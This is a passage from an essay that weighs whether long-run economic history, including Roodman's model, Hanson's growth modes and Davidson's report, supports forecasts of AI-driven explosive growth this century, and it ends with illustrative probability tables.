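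He concludes from the record that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He also concludes, more generally, that the human economy is unstable, so output could soar, collapse or do both in turn. His model has fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. He has also argued that giving it even a little weight alongside a conventional forecast makes expected future output infinite. This is correct, but a weight of one in a trillion would have the same effect, so the infinite average isn't evidence of how likely an explosion is.

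### Carrying the mechanism over to AI

The failed dates do not refute the argument from mechanism, because it implies that growth should stop accelerating when higher output no longer leads to more researchers, and accelerate again if AI restores that link. Davidson sums this up as "this time will be the same", though he accepts that the argument also treats AI as special. Research on AI would have to produce far larger gains than the average research of the past century.

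Whether it would depends on present-day numbers that a historical fit can't supply. The scale exponent for a Malthusian economy is λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α), while r for software is λ / (1 − φ). With α = 2/3, two quite different pairs of values give Roodman's B of 0.55:

| λ | φ | B for a Malthusian economy | r if the same values hold for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

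A software loop on fixed chips would fade under the values in the first row and accelerate sharply under those in the second. We could not determine which set is right even with perfect data on ancient population, and the set that fits the economy as a whole might not fit AI software.

The theory also does not depend on the ancient data, since most of the models that Davidson altered describe modern growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky therefore argues that the theoretical case would hold even if past growth did not fit the pattern, although the overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

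The historical fit still matters because nobody has tested the modern growth models under the conditions AI would create. Semi-endogenous models describe the twentieth century well, but higher output did not produce more workers then. Davidson gives this as a reason to doubt what they predict for an economy where it does. Labour, capital and technology all grew with output only before the demographic transition. If growth accelerated then, the feedback between output and these inputs worked in a real economy, even with wars, bad governments and slow communication.

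The past feedback loop between population and technology is some evidence for the case about AI, but it never pushed world growth far above 3% a year. Its success therefore doesn't show that an economy could build, regulate and adapt fast enough to grow at 30%. The evidence is also poorest for 5000 BCE to 1500, the longest part of the period, and Davidson accepts that if growth didn't accelerate then, much of the empirical support for these theories would disappear. The acceleration after 1500 is much better documented, but a single slow transition could also explain it.

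Because of this weakness, Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that we have less reason to expect a future explosion than we might otherwise suppose. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation drove earlier growth. If he is right about that, the comparison with AI researchers is weaker even if growth did accelerate smoothly.

Garfinkel removes a reason to expect explosive growth, but he doesn't argue that growth will stay steady. His argument barely affects the case for explosive growth that rests on present-day models of automation.

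### Is steady growth a law?

Most long-range economic forecasts rule out explosive growth before any evidence about AI is considered. Davidson describes statistical models in which growth fluctuates around a constant long-run average. Fitted to data since 1900, they predict average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above that average. But the models would assume a constant average even when fitted to a record of obvious acceleration, so the tiny probability they give to 30% growth comes more from that assumption than from the data.

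Experts gave similar answers in a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues. On average, they forecast that output per person would grow 2.1% a year, and none put even a 10% chance on average growth above 6%. This is better evidence against explosive growth, because experts can consider events that a statistical model leaves out. However, the researchers showed them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and did not ask about explosive growth or advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

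Even the modern record may not support steady percentage growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested whether productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, rises each year by a constant percentage or by a constant amount. Their statistical method favoured the constant amount across countries and periods, even when they began by assuming it was unlikely. If productivity now grows by 1.5% a year and keeps adding the same amount, it doubles in 67 years and then grows by only 0.75% a year. Doubting steady percentage growth is therefore a reason to take both a slowdown and an explosion more seriously.

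*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the constant yearly gain became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Philippon suggests, as The Roots of Progress reports, that such breaks happen at random, with a chance of about 0.5–1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 is between 31% and 52%. These breaks show that growth can change, but each was tiny compared with a rise from 3% growth to 30%, so their frequency doesn't show that such a rise is likely.

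### If growth moved in steps

Karnofsky thinks smooth acceleration fits the past reasonably well, though the fit is ambiguous. He argues that even if history was instead a series of growth modes, there would still be a reply to people who demand exceptional evidence for any forecast of faster growth. Growth would have jumped before, so another jump would not break a universal pattern. He considers this reply a little weaker than one based on smooth acceleration.

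The historical case for another jump in growth would be weaker still if the Industrial Revolution was the only one. Davidson replies that anyone who rules out another jump has to explain why growth jumped before but won't again. People in 1600 could not have imagined an industrial economy, so our failure to imagine a faster one proves little. This is a fair reply to someone who is certain that growth won't jump again, but it doesn't make another jump likely.

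In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson found it hard to avoid the conclusion that the economy would probably change dramatically within a century. By December, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode might appear in that time. The later wording is easier to defend, since he had just two economic transitions to work from.

Hanson also argues that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy is large, dense or advanced enough. A new mode would then start as a small sector that already grows at the future rate. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. For the next mode, he points to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two.

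If AI is such a sector, total growth could change quickly. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and about 10 a year or two later. But Hanson warns that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as they become a large share of it, so an ordinary boom and a new growth mode can look identical for years.

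The frequency of jumps is hard to estimate because it depends on whether they are counted per doubling of output or per year. Hanson's preferred model has two jumps in about 26 doublings. If output grows 3% a year, it will double about three more times by 2100. If every doubling carries the same risk of a jump, the chance of another by then is about 22%. If every year carries the same risk, two jumps in 12,000 years give a chance of about 1%.

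Doublings seem a better measure than years, because inventions depend on what people do rather than on how much time passes. But the choice of measure changes the answer by a factor of about twenty, and two jumps are far too few to test it.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson's report gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. Both numbers are lower bounds. An appendix gives his central estimates for growth in world output per person:

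| Growth before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | About 30% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but no explosive growth | About 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% on average | About 25% |
| Below 1.5% on average | About 40% |

The total is slightly above 100% because he rounded the figures. He says that on another day his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. In a blog post for Coefficient Giving, the funder that published the report when it was called Open Philanthropy, he also gives at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

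To reach 30%, he starts with a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top-quality employee could do remotely. He allows two decades for growth to build up, so he asks how likely such AI is by 2080. His answer is a weighted average of three estimates:

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

The 50% is his more cautious version of Cotra's 70% forecast, which was based on computing costs. The 45% comes from surveys of AI experts, and the 15% comes from his earlier comparison of AI with other technologies.

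He then considers whether such AI would cause explosive growth, and gives about 80% weight to theories in which research drives growth. If nearly all of his 30% chance of explosive growth depends on a virtual worker, the implied chance of explosive growth once one arrives in time is about two thirds. Long-run history affects only this estimate, by helping to choose between theories, and not the 44% chance that a virtual worker arrives in time.

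Davidson's 2025 forecast with Houlden concerns AI software after full automation, not world output this century, so it does not replace these figures. But they rely on his old estimates of when AI will arrive. One of the expert surveys dates from 2017, and several forecasters have since shortened their timelines. If the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 were 90% and everything else stayed the same, his 30% estimate would rise to about 60%.

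### An illustrative calculation

The simple calculation in the next table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show how much the shape of past growth should matter to a forecast. Each account of history gets a weight and two probabilities that growth reaches 30% a year by 2100, one based only on the growth record and the other assuming that AI able to replace most workers arrives in time.

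| Account of past growth | Weight | Chance from the growth record alone | Chance if AI can replace most workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| A series of jumps | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| One transition | 30% | 2% | 30% |

The 50% roughly matches Davidson's model that starts from today's growth, and the 20% matches the count of jumps per doubling. The chances in the last column are closer together because theory and present-day evidence support them regardless of what happened in the Bronze Age. A forecast is the sum of the chances, each multiplied by its weight. From the growth record alone, this is 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 27%.

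| Weights (smooth, jumps, one transition) | Forecast from the growth record alone | Forecast if AI can replace most workers |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 39% | 54% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 27% | 47% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 12% | 38% |

The forecast from the growth record falls by more than two thirds from the top row to the bottom row, while the forecast with AI falls by less than a third. Someone who thought AI would have the same effect under all three accounts could ignore the weights.

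Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each one by how likely the new evidence was under that account. Suppose the lack of acceleration since 1960 had a 10% chance under smooth acceleration and a 40% chance under each of the other two accounts. The middle row's weights of 40%, 30% and 30% become 14%, 43% and 43%. The forecast from the growth record then drops from 27% to 17%, and the forecast with AI from 47% to 41%.

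This update is right for someone who extends the curve, but not for someone who thinks smooth acceleration depended on population growth. On the second view, falling fertility explains the slowdown, so the slowdown isn't evidence against smooth acceleration and the weights stay the same. But the loop can't restart without new researchers, so the 50% in the first table should be close to zero. The forecast from the growth record alone is then about 7%, while the forecast with AI remains 47%.

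Each forecast with AI still has to be multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives in time. At a 45% chance, the middle row's 47% becomes 21%, and at 90% it becomes 42%. Doubling that chance therefore changes the result more than switching from the top row's view of history to the bottom row's.
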